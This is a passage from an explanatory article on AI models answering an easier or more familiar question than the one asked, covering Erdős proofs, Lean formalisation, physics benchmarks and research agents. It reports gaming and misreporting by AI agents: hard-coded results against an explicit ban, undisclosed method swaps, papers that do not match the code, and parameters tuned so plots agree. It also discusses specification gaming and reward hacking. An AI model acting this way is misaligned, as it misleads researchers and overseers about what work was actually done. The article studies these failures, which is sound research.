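The paper's results on FirstProof are a small piece of evidence. FirstProof is a set of ten problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research and released in February 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes this first set as an informal experiment. The organisers did not grade solutions to it, so Aletheia's grades come from experts whom Google DeepMind consulted. Aletheia attempted the set twice, using a different underlying model each time, and returned solutions to the same six problems in both runs. The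 experts judged nine of the 12 solutions correct, although they disagreed about one of the nine. They found two others inadequate or flawed, and marked the remaining one, a solution to Problem 5, "Misinterpreted".

The other run solved Problem 5 correctly from the same text, so the wording alone can't explain the misreading. But one case doesn't establish a tendency, and the grade doesn't show whether the mistaken reading was easier. Misreading was also much rarer here than among the valid Erdős solutions, perhaps because the authors wrote their problems for this purpose, or because the models were newer. The companion paper describes the model behind the Erdős run as substantially weaker.

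Altered puzzles reveal a tendency in models to choose the most familiar reading of a question, which differs from a tendency to choose the easiest one. Both lead to the same reading when the textbook meaning of a term also makes the problem trivial. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, includes an Erdős problem of this kind. The problem's source mentions "subgraphs", meaning parts of a graph. In the textbook definition, a subgraph may leave out some of the lines between the points it keeps. Erdős meant induced subgraphs, which must keep all those lines, and without that requirement the problem is trivial. If a model solved the trivial version, either tendency could be the reason.

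In altered puzzles, a preference for familiar questions and a preference for easy ones usually lead to different answers. When only the goat has to cross the river, the easiest answer is a single trip, yet many models gave the long solution for the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. Gemini also gave a longer answer than necessary when it organised heats for six horses. A preference for easy questions would have led to the right answer in both cases.

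When a model replies briefly, the familiar reading may be the easiest one, because the model can reproduce a famous solution from memory. Reciting the seven crossings would then take less effort than working out what has changed. But this explanation fits badly with the small DeepSeek model in the study by Lee and colleagues, which rejected a simple reading and reasoned at length about a harder one.

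Open problems also differ from puzzles in that they have no known solution for a model to reproduce, even when it recognises the problem. If the model produces a valid proof, the proof is more likely to be for an easy reading of the problem than for the intended one.

### Does specification gaming explain it?

In the companion paper, Feng and colleagues write that Aletheia's misreadings align with two related tendencies, specification gaming and reward hacking. Specification gaming means satisfying a task as literally stated while missing its purpose. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the system's designers wanted.

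The term "specification gaming" describes the result in many of the 50 cases. For example, the proof of Erdős-75 satisfies the statement in the prompt but doesn't solve the intended problem. The term still applies when a person wrote the flawed statement, because specification gaming usually relies on a faulty specification.

The term is less well supported as an explanation of why it happened. Aletheia stops when its checker approves a solution, and a proof of an easy reading can end the search as well as a proof of the intended one. This favours easy readings even if the model never compares readings or prefers the easier one. To test whether training had taught the model such a preference, researchers could look for reasoning in which it considers both readings and picks the easier, or make one reading harder without changing the other and see whether the model switches. The two papers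 by Feng and colleagues report no such test.

Most failures on altered puzzles are not specification gaming, because the answer fails to meet the task's literal wording as well as its purpose. An example is a model that gives a Fibonacci number when asked about a pair of permanently infertile rabbits.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Lean can remove almost all doubt about whether a proof is valid. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. If the two differ, Lean will certify a valid proof of a different theorem. This matters more as such proofs become common. By 17 October 2026, the public database recorded Lean solutions for 318 of the 1,221 Erdős problems, according to Willems in *Erdős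 problems in the AI era*.

Erdős Problem 124 became the best-known example. In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev selected several open problems and gave their formal statements to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for writing Lean proofs, before going to bed. Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that it had solved Problem 124 by morning.

The problem starts with a set of whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, called bases, all different and all at least 3, for which

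1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. For example, 14 = 9 + 4 + 1.

In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers include d⁰ = 1, so every base supplies a 1, which makes the proof short. Let x be any one of the powers. For each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the bases, the total over all of them is at least x − 1, so x is at most one more than the sum of the smaller powers. If the smaller powers can make every number up to their total S, adding x extends this to every number up to S + x. This principle, known as Brown's criterion, shows that every positive whole number can be made.

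The version that Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li published in 1996 leaves out the 1s and sometimes other small powers. It also requires that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. Without that condition, the bases could all be even, and then no sum of their powers could be odd. Leaving out the 1s lowers the sum of each base's smaller powers by one, so the combined sum may no longer reach x − 1 and the short proof fails. This version still appeared to be open when Alexeev wrote about it in December 2025.

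Erdős restated the problem in two collections in 1997 without the condition on common factors. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Bloom wrote that the AI had solved the easier of two versions and that its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem, but called this speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it.

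Aristotle clearly solved an easier version of Problem 124, but it did not change the question. It proved the formal statement it was given, and any change to the question came from Erdős in 1997. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier one.

People and models can also introduce errors when they translate a problem into Lean. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. They attribute 252 of these to the translation, 23 to unstated conventions and 16 to mistakes in the source. In one case, a definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean gives each polynomial infinitely many coefficients, which are zero beyond its highest power. Because zero is even, no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

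Automatic provers are good at finding such gaps. In 1994, Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian disproved Erdős Problem 56 with a counterexample in which one parameter was 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their proof, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2, because the statement lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had taken for granted. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its contributors regularly run provers on the collection and that the results mainly reveal faulty statements. As with Aletheia, a search for anything provable finds the faulty statements first.

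Most formal results still have value despite such mistakes. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources, but only three of them weakened the intended claim. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, and the other four were impossible to prove as stated.

### Fixed statements and famous problems

A benchmark can prevent a model from choosing an easy reading by fixing the statement in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) did this for 68 conjectures, which Bloom selected from 652 open problems as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each model had to prove or disprove a fixed Lean statement of the conjecture. A program rejected any proof that changed the theorem or any definition it relied on.

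This has the mathematician interpret the problem instead of the model. Bloom reviewed the team's automatically translated statements. When a problem could be read as several different questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

Each model had one attempt and $300 for each conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. These scores aren't directly comparable with Aletheia's 13 out of 700, because these problems are much harder on average and the models also had to write their proofs in Lean.

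One of the five was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was, Erdős said, perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) have this property, with N = 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any such fraction, some set has an N below that fraction of 2ⁿ. It solved the problem exactly as Bloom had fixed it.

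The paper also describes a case in which the answer depended on the meaning of one word. An earlier agent had attempted all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available and resolved nine, including statements from Problem 741. Part of that problem concerns the "density" of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. The share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher, so mathematicians also speak of upper and lower density, the highest and lowest levels to which it keeps returning. The problem's wording could reasonably refer to any of the three. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open.

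A famous problem can also have an easier reading. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Clay Millennium Prize Problems asks whether smooth solutions always exist or can break down. The official statement offers four alternatives, A to D, and C and D allow an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI proved C and D in September 2026. Scientific American explains that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether solutions break down.

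OpenAI therefore answered the official question but not the one that many mathematicians had in mind. It chose the version explicitly rather than substituting it silently, giving A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Its Lean proof also used a statement that Formal Conjectures had already published, so OpenAI did not tailor the statement to its proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that mathematicians still disputed whether the formal version captured the informal one. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof, produced with heavy use of AI, that solutions can break down without any force.

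A lack of mathematical ability is also not a good general explanation for solving the wrong problem. Aletheia's 50 misdirected solutions were valid proofs, some far from trivial. Models have since become much stronger. Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, along with a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines. The conjecture has long had a precise, settled statement, so there was no easier reading to solve instead.

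Such successes do not show how the same models would read a loosely worded problem. The closest recent counterpart to the Aletheia run is OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu records that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen. These counts of corrections do not show how many proofs answered a question other than the intended one.

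## Replacing the action or method that was asked for

A model can also keep the question but change what it does to answer it. "Action" here can mean the act someone has to judge in a dilemma, the procedure someone has asked for in research, or, in physics, a formula from which physicists derive a theory's equations of motion. In physics, a different action can therefore mean a different theory.

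In the altered trolley problem, the five people are already dead. If a model defends pulling the lever as a way to save them, it is judging a different act from the one it was asked about. The research cases mostly involve procedures, but a few involve the action of a theory.

### Rewriting a theory of gravity

Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a computer algebra program and nine problems about modified theories of gravity. In each, Claude had to work out how small disturbances behave on a given background spacetime. One theory adds a term to the action of general relativity, where R measures the curvature of spacetime and M and β are constants:

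(M²/2)R + βR²

Claude worked with a different action, which has an extra field σ:

(M²/2 + 2βσ)R − βσ²

The equation of motion for σ gives σ = R, and substituting this turns the second action back into the first. The two therefore describe the same theory, but the second avoids the higher derivatives that make the calculation hard. The prompt had ruled out a different reformulation but not this one, so Claude's change was legitimate. Claude used the same trick on a problem with a general function f(R). Hell and Thiele accepted the answer but pointed out that the two actions are strictly equivalent only if the second derivative of f isn't zero.

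In a more serious change, Claude correctly solved a problem set in flat spacetime, judged the result too trivial, and analysed a curved spacetime instead. The question may have encouraged this because it included a cosmological constant, which must be zero for flat spacetime to satisfy the theory's equations.

With a shorter set of worked examples in the prompt, Claude read "flat background" as an expanding universe in all three flat-spacetime problems. The term is ambiguous because cosmologists also call an expanding universe flat if space itself isn't curved. Claude solved all three problems after Hell and Thiele defined the term and replaced one of the examples. Here, Claude had changed the setting of the theory rather than its action.

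### Reproducing physics papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can follow a method exactly. The Peking University benchmark has 30 tasks in fields such as nuclear physics, plasma physics and quantum optics. The agent gets a published paper and instructions, writes the code from scratch, and runs it to produce data that should match the paper's figures. Physicists have already reproduced every result, so an automated grader can compare the agent's work with theirs.

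The data count for 60% of the score and the code for 30%. Understanding the method and producing all the requested files count for 5% each. Each agent attempted every task three times.

| Agent and model | Method understood (%) | Code (%) | Data (%) | Files produced (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 90.0 | 28.5 |
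| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 61.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
| OpenCode, Minimax 2.7 | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67.0 | 17.9 |

To count as successful on the benchmark, a reproduction had to score above 90% on all four measures, and no agent achieved this in any task. The agents were much better at describing a method than at carrying it out. The same GPT model scored 5.5 points higher in Codex than in OpenCode, so the results depend partly on the software around the model.

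Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes. In one task, a missing factor of i (the square root of −1) left a whole array without valid numbers. Agents also wrote programs that needed too much memory or time, and they rarely traced a strange result back to its cause. In other cases, they used a simpler algorithm, switched to a more familiar convention or made up the data. Qiu and colleagues don't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so we can't tell from the scores how often agents replaced the method.

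An agent was asked to reproduce a paper on lattice QCD, which simulates quarks on a grid of points. The paper wrote the theory's action in terms of the quark mass, but the agent used a modern form with a "hopping parameter", κ, which expresses the mass in another way. This change of convention could have been harmless if the agent had converted everything consistently. But the agent took the paper's symbol k to mean κ, when it stood for the string tension, a measure of how strongly quarks are bound together, so the calculation mixed two incompatible sets of parameters.

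### A nucleus in a fixed potential

The clearest replacement of a method came in a task on the structure of atomic nuclei. It required the full Skyrme–Hartree–Fock equations. The protons and neutrons in a nucleus have no central body to orbit and are held together by the forces between them. The Hartree–Fock method approximates these forces with an average field in which each particle moves, and the Skyrme force is a simplified force for calculating that field. Because the particles create the field that they move in, the calculation has to go round in a loop:

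1. Guess how the particles are distributed.
2. Calculate the field that this distribution would produce.
3. Find the states that particles can occupy in that field.
4. Use those states to update the distribution, and repeat until the field stops changing.

In textbook form, the equation for each state φ and its energy e is:

[−∇·(ħ²/2m*)∇ + U + spin–orbit term] φ = eφ

Here U is the average field, and m* is an effective mass, used because particles in a nucleus move as if their mass were different. The spin–orbit term makes a particle's energy depend on how its spin lines up with its orbital motion. All three depend on the other particles and change with each pass through the loop.

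The agent instead solved a simplified Schrödinger equation for one particle in a fixed potential V. The basic form is:

[−(ħ²/2m)∇² + V] φ = eφ

No term in this equation depends on the other particles. The agent had in effect kept step 3 but dropped the loop, the effective mass, and the fields that depend on density.

Total binding energies and nuclear radii still came out fairly close, but the energies of individual particle states were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV (million electronvolts). The benchmark allowed an error of 0.5 MeV.

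A crude model can get the radius and total binding energy roughly right because these vary fairly smoothly from one nucleus to the next. A potential of about the right width and depth will hold the particles in about the right volume. The individual energies are much more sensitive to the parts the agent left out, so someone who checked only the radii and binding energies could easily conclude that the code worked.

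The replacement also changed the question. A Skyrme–Hartree–Fock calculation shows what energies follow from a particular force between protons and neutrons. A fixed potential contains no such force, so even a perfect solution couldn't test it. The agent instead answered a standard exercise about the energy levels of a particle in a given potential. Qiu and colleagues don't report whether the agent disclosed the replacement, so it may not have been a silent substitution.

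### From simplified code to the abstract

Another PRBench task shows how replacing a step can affect a figure. The task required the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for studying chains of interacting quantum particles. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the chain grows, because n particles with two states each have 2ⁿ joint states, or about 10³⁰ for 100 particles. DMRG keeps only the most important states. It builds up the chain in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the approximation.

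In one agent's code, the sweeping stage just repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures did not use the simulation at all. They produced exponential decay curves from constants written into the code, although the task had explicitly prohibited hard-coded results. The files had the right format, but the data in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

PRBench didn't ask the agent to write a paper, but suppose that it had gone on to write one from these files. The question would have changed at each stage:

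| Stage | What it contains | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | DMRG with full sweeps | How does this quantum system behave? |
| Code | The warm-up, run again | What does the first approximation give? |
| Figure | A curve with preset constants | What does this exponential look like? |
| Hypothetical abstract | "DMRG shows exponential decay" | None, because the decay was an assumption |

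The agent had put the decay into the simulation, so nothing in the simulation could have contradicted it. A reader of the abstract would think that the decay was a result of the simulation.

The last step, from code to written claim, also occurs in real AI-written papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes one whose stated method was a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with evolutionary search guided by a language model. The code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The reported performance could be accurate, but it would measure the routing procedure, not the method the paper described.

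An abstract can also change the question by leaving out results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. The agent added the missing conditions after a reviewer pointed them out.

### How often research agents change the method

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) use "implementation drift" to mean an agent's gradual move towards simpler, more familiar solutions when it runs into difficulty. They had AI agents attempt four machine-learning research projects from idea to paper. Three failed, and drift was among the main causes each time.

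One of these projects was meant to combine a world model, which predicts the results of actions, with planning by searching through possible futures. The planning errors were supposed to help train the world model. The run hit computing limits with 1% of the training done, and Claude rewrote the program to use a simpler actor–critic method, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another evaluates them. The new program could run faster, but it no longer tested the idea. Claude mentioned the change in its log, but someone who saw only the results would not have known about it. *Agon* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a training run with a bug times out, and the agent assumes the run is too slow and substitutes something simpler.

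In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in 117 computer science papers, 39 from each of three agents. They compared each agent's experimental plan, code, results and finished paper. Departures from the plan included missing comparisons and tests that the agent never ran. A paper had a mismatch if the methods, settings or numbers it described differed from those in the agent's files.

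| Agent and model | Departed from the plan (%) | Paper didn't match the files (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 17.9 | 31 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 20.5 | 5 |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 33.3 | 77 |

Codex departed from its plans slightly more often than Claude Code did, but its papers were far more likely to match its files. This suggests that Codex usually reported what it had done. Changing a plan is normal in research and misleads readers only when the paper doesn't disclose it. The mismatches also include invented results, so Kimi Code's 77% mismatch rate doesn't show how often it simplified its methods.

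These problems were hard to see from the papers alone. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points.

Rates also vary between systems built for research. *ScientistOne* checked whether the method described in a paper matched the code, and for one system it matched in only three of 15 papers. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, which had one mismatch, so it needs independent confirmation.

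Agents sometimes move towards a less impressive claim. In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. All these measurements predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so they don't show how often the newest models change a method without reporting it.

### Schwartz's paper with Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation using only text prompts. In an account that Anthropic published in 2026, he describes what a specialist can find by checking every step. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. Standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Claude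 produced a professional-looking draft paper within days.

Some of the problems arose because Claude changed the method. The central formula, which splits the prediction into parts that can be calculated separately, was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Everything later in the paper depended on it, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm the error. When he asked for code for a more precise calculation, Claude simplified a formula to match patterns from other examples. It also kept returning to textbook conventions, even after writing down the different ones the paper used.

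Claude also tuned parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band based on hard, jet and soft variations. Claude decided that the hard variations were too large and dropped them, then altered the curve to make it smoother. This was partly a change of method, since Claude left out a requested step, but its reason was how the result looked.

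A formula copied from another system will often disagree with a simulation, which gives the researcher a reason to look for a mistake. If the model then tunes the parameters until the two agree, the researcher loses that warning. The final, correct plot looked much like the faked one, so Schwartz couldn't have told them apart by appearance.

Claude fixed the central formula after Schwartz identified the faulty part in a short prompt and told it to derive the missing piece from first principles. It had more trouble recognising the error than correcting it. This is one person's account of one project and gives no error rates. But Schwartz had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so he was well placed to recognise a changed method.

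### The dispute over Hsu's paper

It's harder to show that a method answers the wrong question when experts disagree about what the question means. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether nonlinear changes to quantum field theory can be compatible with relativity. In a nonlinear theory, unlike in ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule for how a state changes depends on the state itself. According to the paper's acknowledgements, AI helped mainly with checking, formatting and related work, but in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu credits GPT-5 with the main idea.

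That idea was to test whether predictions depend on how one divides spacetime into successive moments, since relativity has no universal "now". Imagine moving a slice of spacetime slightly forward at a point x, then at a distant point y. Doing the two in the opposite order should lead to the same state, Ψ:

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] Ψ = 0

The symbols δ/δσ stand for the small forward moves, and the brackets stand for the difference between making those moves in one order and in the other. The points must be too far apart for even light to travel between them in time.

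Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this criterion tests for locality instead of nonlinearity. A local theory builds its rule for change from quantities at single points, while a nonlocal one combines quantities at separate points. Applying the criterion to both kinds gives this pattern:

| | Local | Nonlocal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
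| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

The result depends only on the column. Yet Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed more than 30 years ago that local nonlinear theories also conflict with relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled particles whose spins are always opposite, and the rule for Bob's particle depends on its average spin, which starts at zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds spin up, Bob's is now spin down. Its average is then −1, so the rule changes at once, however far away Bob is. The criterion doesn't cover this conflict because it leaves out entanglement and measurement.

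Hsu acknowledges in his paper that the local nonlinear theory passes, but only if microcausality holds, meaning that operations at such distant points don't affect each other. He argues that nonlinear evolution destroys this property, so the theory fails after all. In a comment on Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025), he adds that the criterion rules out a newer nonlinear theory by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, who believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, agrees that this could be useful, although the criterion rules out that theory because the theory is nonlocal.

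Later work contradicts Hsu on microcausality. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, accepts the criterion as a test of covariance but shows that local nonlinear theories satisfy it. He extended the argument in September in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*. How the state changes depends on the initial state, but for any given initial state the change still preserves microcausality. In November, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) also treated as rebutted the claim that nonlinear theories typically fail the test.

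Diósi and Oppenheim disagree about what the criterion should cover. Diósi separates covariance from causality, so a theory can meet the criterion even if measurements on entangled particles allow faster-than-light signals. Oppenheim counts such signals as a violation of relativity. On Diósi's narrower reading, the criterion addresses the question in Hsu's paper, but the answer for local theories is the opposite of Hsu's. On Oppenheim's broader reading, the criterion misses the main obstacle. On either reading, it can't show that nonlinearity itself is the problem, so Oppenheim's central objection holds.

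The case is still not a clear example of silent substitution. According to Kajuri, Hsu had suggested only a general direction and GPT-5 then proposed the approach, so there was no requested method for it to replace. The paper also states the criterion, so other physicists could compare it with the question.

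## Why models drift towards familiar versions

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model might answer a familiar question instead of the one it was asked. Common tasks and answers may be more probable outputs. The model may answer from memory instead of using the information in the prompt, or familiar wording may lead it to use a familiar procedure. Training may also have rewarded it for always giving an answer. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they would lead to different errors, so experiments can partly separate them.

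### Common tasks and probable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) traced many of language models' odd failures to autoregression, the next-word prediction that makes up most of their training. They predicted that a model would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text. They expected the input's probability to have a smaller effect. They expected all three effects even when a fixed rule determines the answer.

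Shift ciphers are a good test, because the rule is to move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Other comparisons also came out as predicted:

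| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable (%) | Accuracy, less probable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Correct answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Correct answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input sentence | 21 | 11 |

Models can be more likely to make errors on rare tasks, but the wrong answer is not always the answer to a more common task. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The Fahrenheit formula would have given 622.4, so GPT-4 got the unusual calculation wrong without substituting the usual one.

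*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), from researchers at MIT, looked at tasks with an obvious default, such as addition, which is usually done in base 10. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, so a model that answers 89 has added in base 10. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) reports that, across the study's 11 tasks, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 consistently did worse when the usual conditions changed. But models that did well under the usual conditions also tended to do well under the changed ones, so some of their ability carried over. Spatial reasoning was an exception, since GPT-4 had the best score under the usual conditions and also the largest drop. The MIT researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

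Reasoning models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated four of the tasks from *Embers of Autoregression* with o1, which did much better than earlier models in many of the tests. But o1's accuracy still depended on how probable the correct answer was.

A newer test only partly supports the frequency explanation. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for that country's capital. If frequency matters, models should give the memorised capital more often for countries that people write about more. This happened in 17 of the 31 models. Qwen3-32B, the largest, showed no relationship between the two.

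Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may learn so much about even rarely mentioned countries that frequency stops mattering. They also had to estimate frequency from a general word list, which may not match Qwen's training data. How often something appears in text is a rough guide to what a particular model has learned. Fascendini and colleagues avoided this problem in their riddle study by checking whether each model could recite each riddle, and they found a clear link between reciting a riddle and making errors on its altered version.

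### Answering from memory

If a model answers a changed question from memory, its wrong answers should match the answer to the original question, and it should give more of them when it has memorized the original well. Larger models memorize more, so they could do worse than smaller ones on changed questions.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, tested this by giving new values to 15 constants. They told 18 models to redefine π, for example, as 4.5, 500 or −10, or to swap it for another constant such as Planck's. The easiest questions asked for simple facts such as the first digit of π, the next for π multiplied by 3, and the hardest required several steps, such as calculating the Earth's surface area. The researchers called an answer "anchored" if it would have been right with the ordinary value.

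The table shows the hardest questions combined with the hardest swaps, for the models whose sizes are known.

| Model | Correct with ordinary values (%) | Anchored after the swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 70B | 80.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama 405B | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 53.3 | 73.3 |

Anchoring rose with model size in both model families. In a multiple-choice version, where the ordinary answer was one of the options, Llama 405B anchored on 93% of these questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. Worked examples in the prompt reduced anchoring but didn't eliminate it.

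The finthat larger models anchor more is less certain than it looks. Each percentage is out of 15 questions, so Llama's rise from 20% to 53% is only a change from three anchored answers to eight. Smaller models also had fewer chances to anchor, because a model can't give the usual answer if it can't work it out. Llama 8B got eight of the ordinary questions right and gave three anchored answers, while Llama 405B got 11 right and gave eight anchored answers. That still suggests an effect of size. But Mistral 7B got five right and gave four anchored answers, while the larger Mixtral got ten right and gave seven, so anchoring didn't increase relative to the number of ordinary questions answered correctly.

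The hardest questions are also ambiguous. "What is the Earth's surface area?" doesn't include π, and redefining a symbol doesn't change the Earth's size. If π is −10, the usual formula gives a negative area, so a model that answers 510 million square kilometres has arguably answered the question correctly as posed. On the multiplication-style questions, most of which include the constant by name, anchoring after the hardest swaps fell from 27% in the smallest Llama model to 7% in the largest. So larger models can follow a redefinition when the question clearly requires it.

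Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models relied more on memory, across all six kinds of fact they tested. This is again partly because the small models hadn't learned the facts. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt. Returning to memory also isn't always an error, since "Warsaw" is a sensible reply to someone who has just called London the capital of Poland.

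There is also evidence against a general tendency for models to favour memory over the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models gave the memorised answer only 24% of the time, averaged over models and kinds of fact. In one part of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the text in the prompt at least 94% of the time, even on the facts where their confidence was highest. The same paper cites an earlier study in which an irrelevant passage made models abandon a correct answer in over 60% of cases.

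The difference may lie in how much the model has to do with the new information. It can copy "London" straight from the prompt. To use a new value of π, or the fact that a pair of rabbits is infertile, it has to carry the change through a calculation that appeared many times in its training without the change. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studied questions like these, which combine a changed fact with others from memory. Models often ignored the changed fact, but sometimes they relied on it too much and ignored what they had learned in training. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, helped little. Including such examples in the main training helped more but could make the models worse at ordinary factual questions.

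### Looking for recall inside the model

If recall and reading the prompt used separate parts of a model, researchers could check which part was active when the model gave the old answer to an altered puzzle. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports a separation of this kind. Disabling the parts associated with recall sharply reduced accuracy on factual questions but did not affect reasoning, and disabling the parts associated with reasoning had the opposite effect. Changing the model and observing the result is the right way to test for this separation, but the experiment used only 60 questions.

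Other work suggests that the parts of a model don't have fixed roles. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) examined attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Earlier researchers had sorted some of them into "memory heads" and "context heads". When the prompt contained false information in a fluent passage instead of a single swapped name, half of the most influential context heads began to favour memory. Disabling a supposed memory head could therefore improve the answer to one prompt but worsen the answer to another.

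*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) proposes that a single pattern of internal activity governs the balance between reasoning and memorization. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one such pattern can distinguish reasoning questions from factual ones, but examines whether it remains the same after further training. Distinguishing the two kinds of question also doesn't show why a model answered one of them incorrectly. An altered puzzle is hard to classify this way because it requires reasoning but looks like a question to answer from memory.

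### Familiar wording

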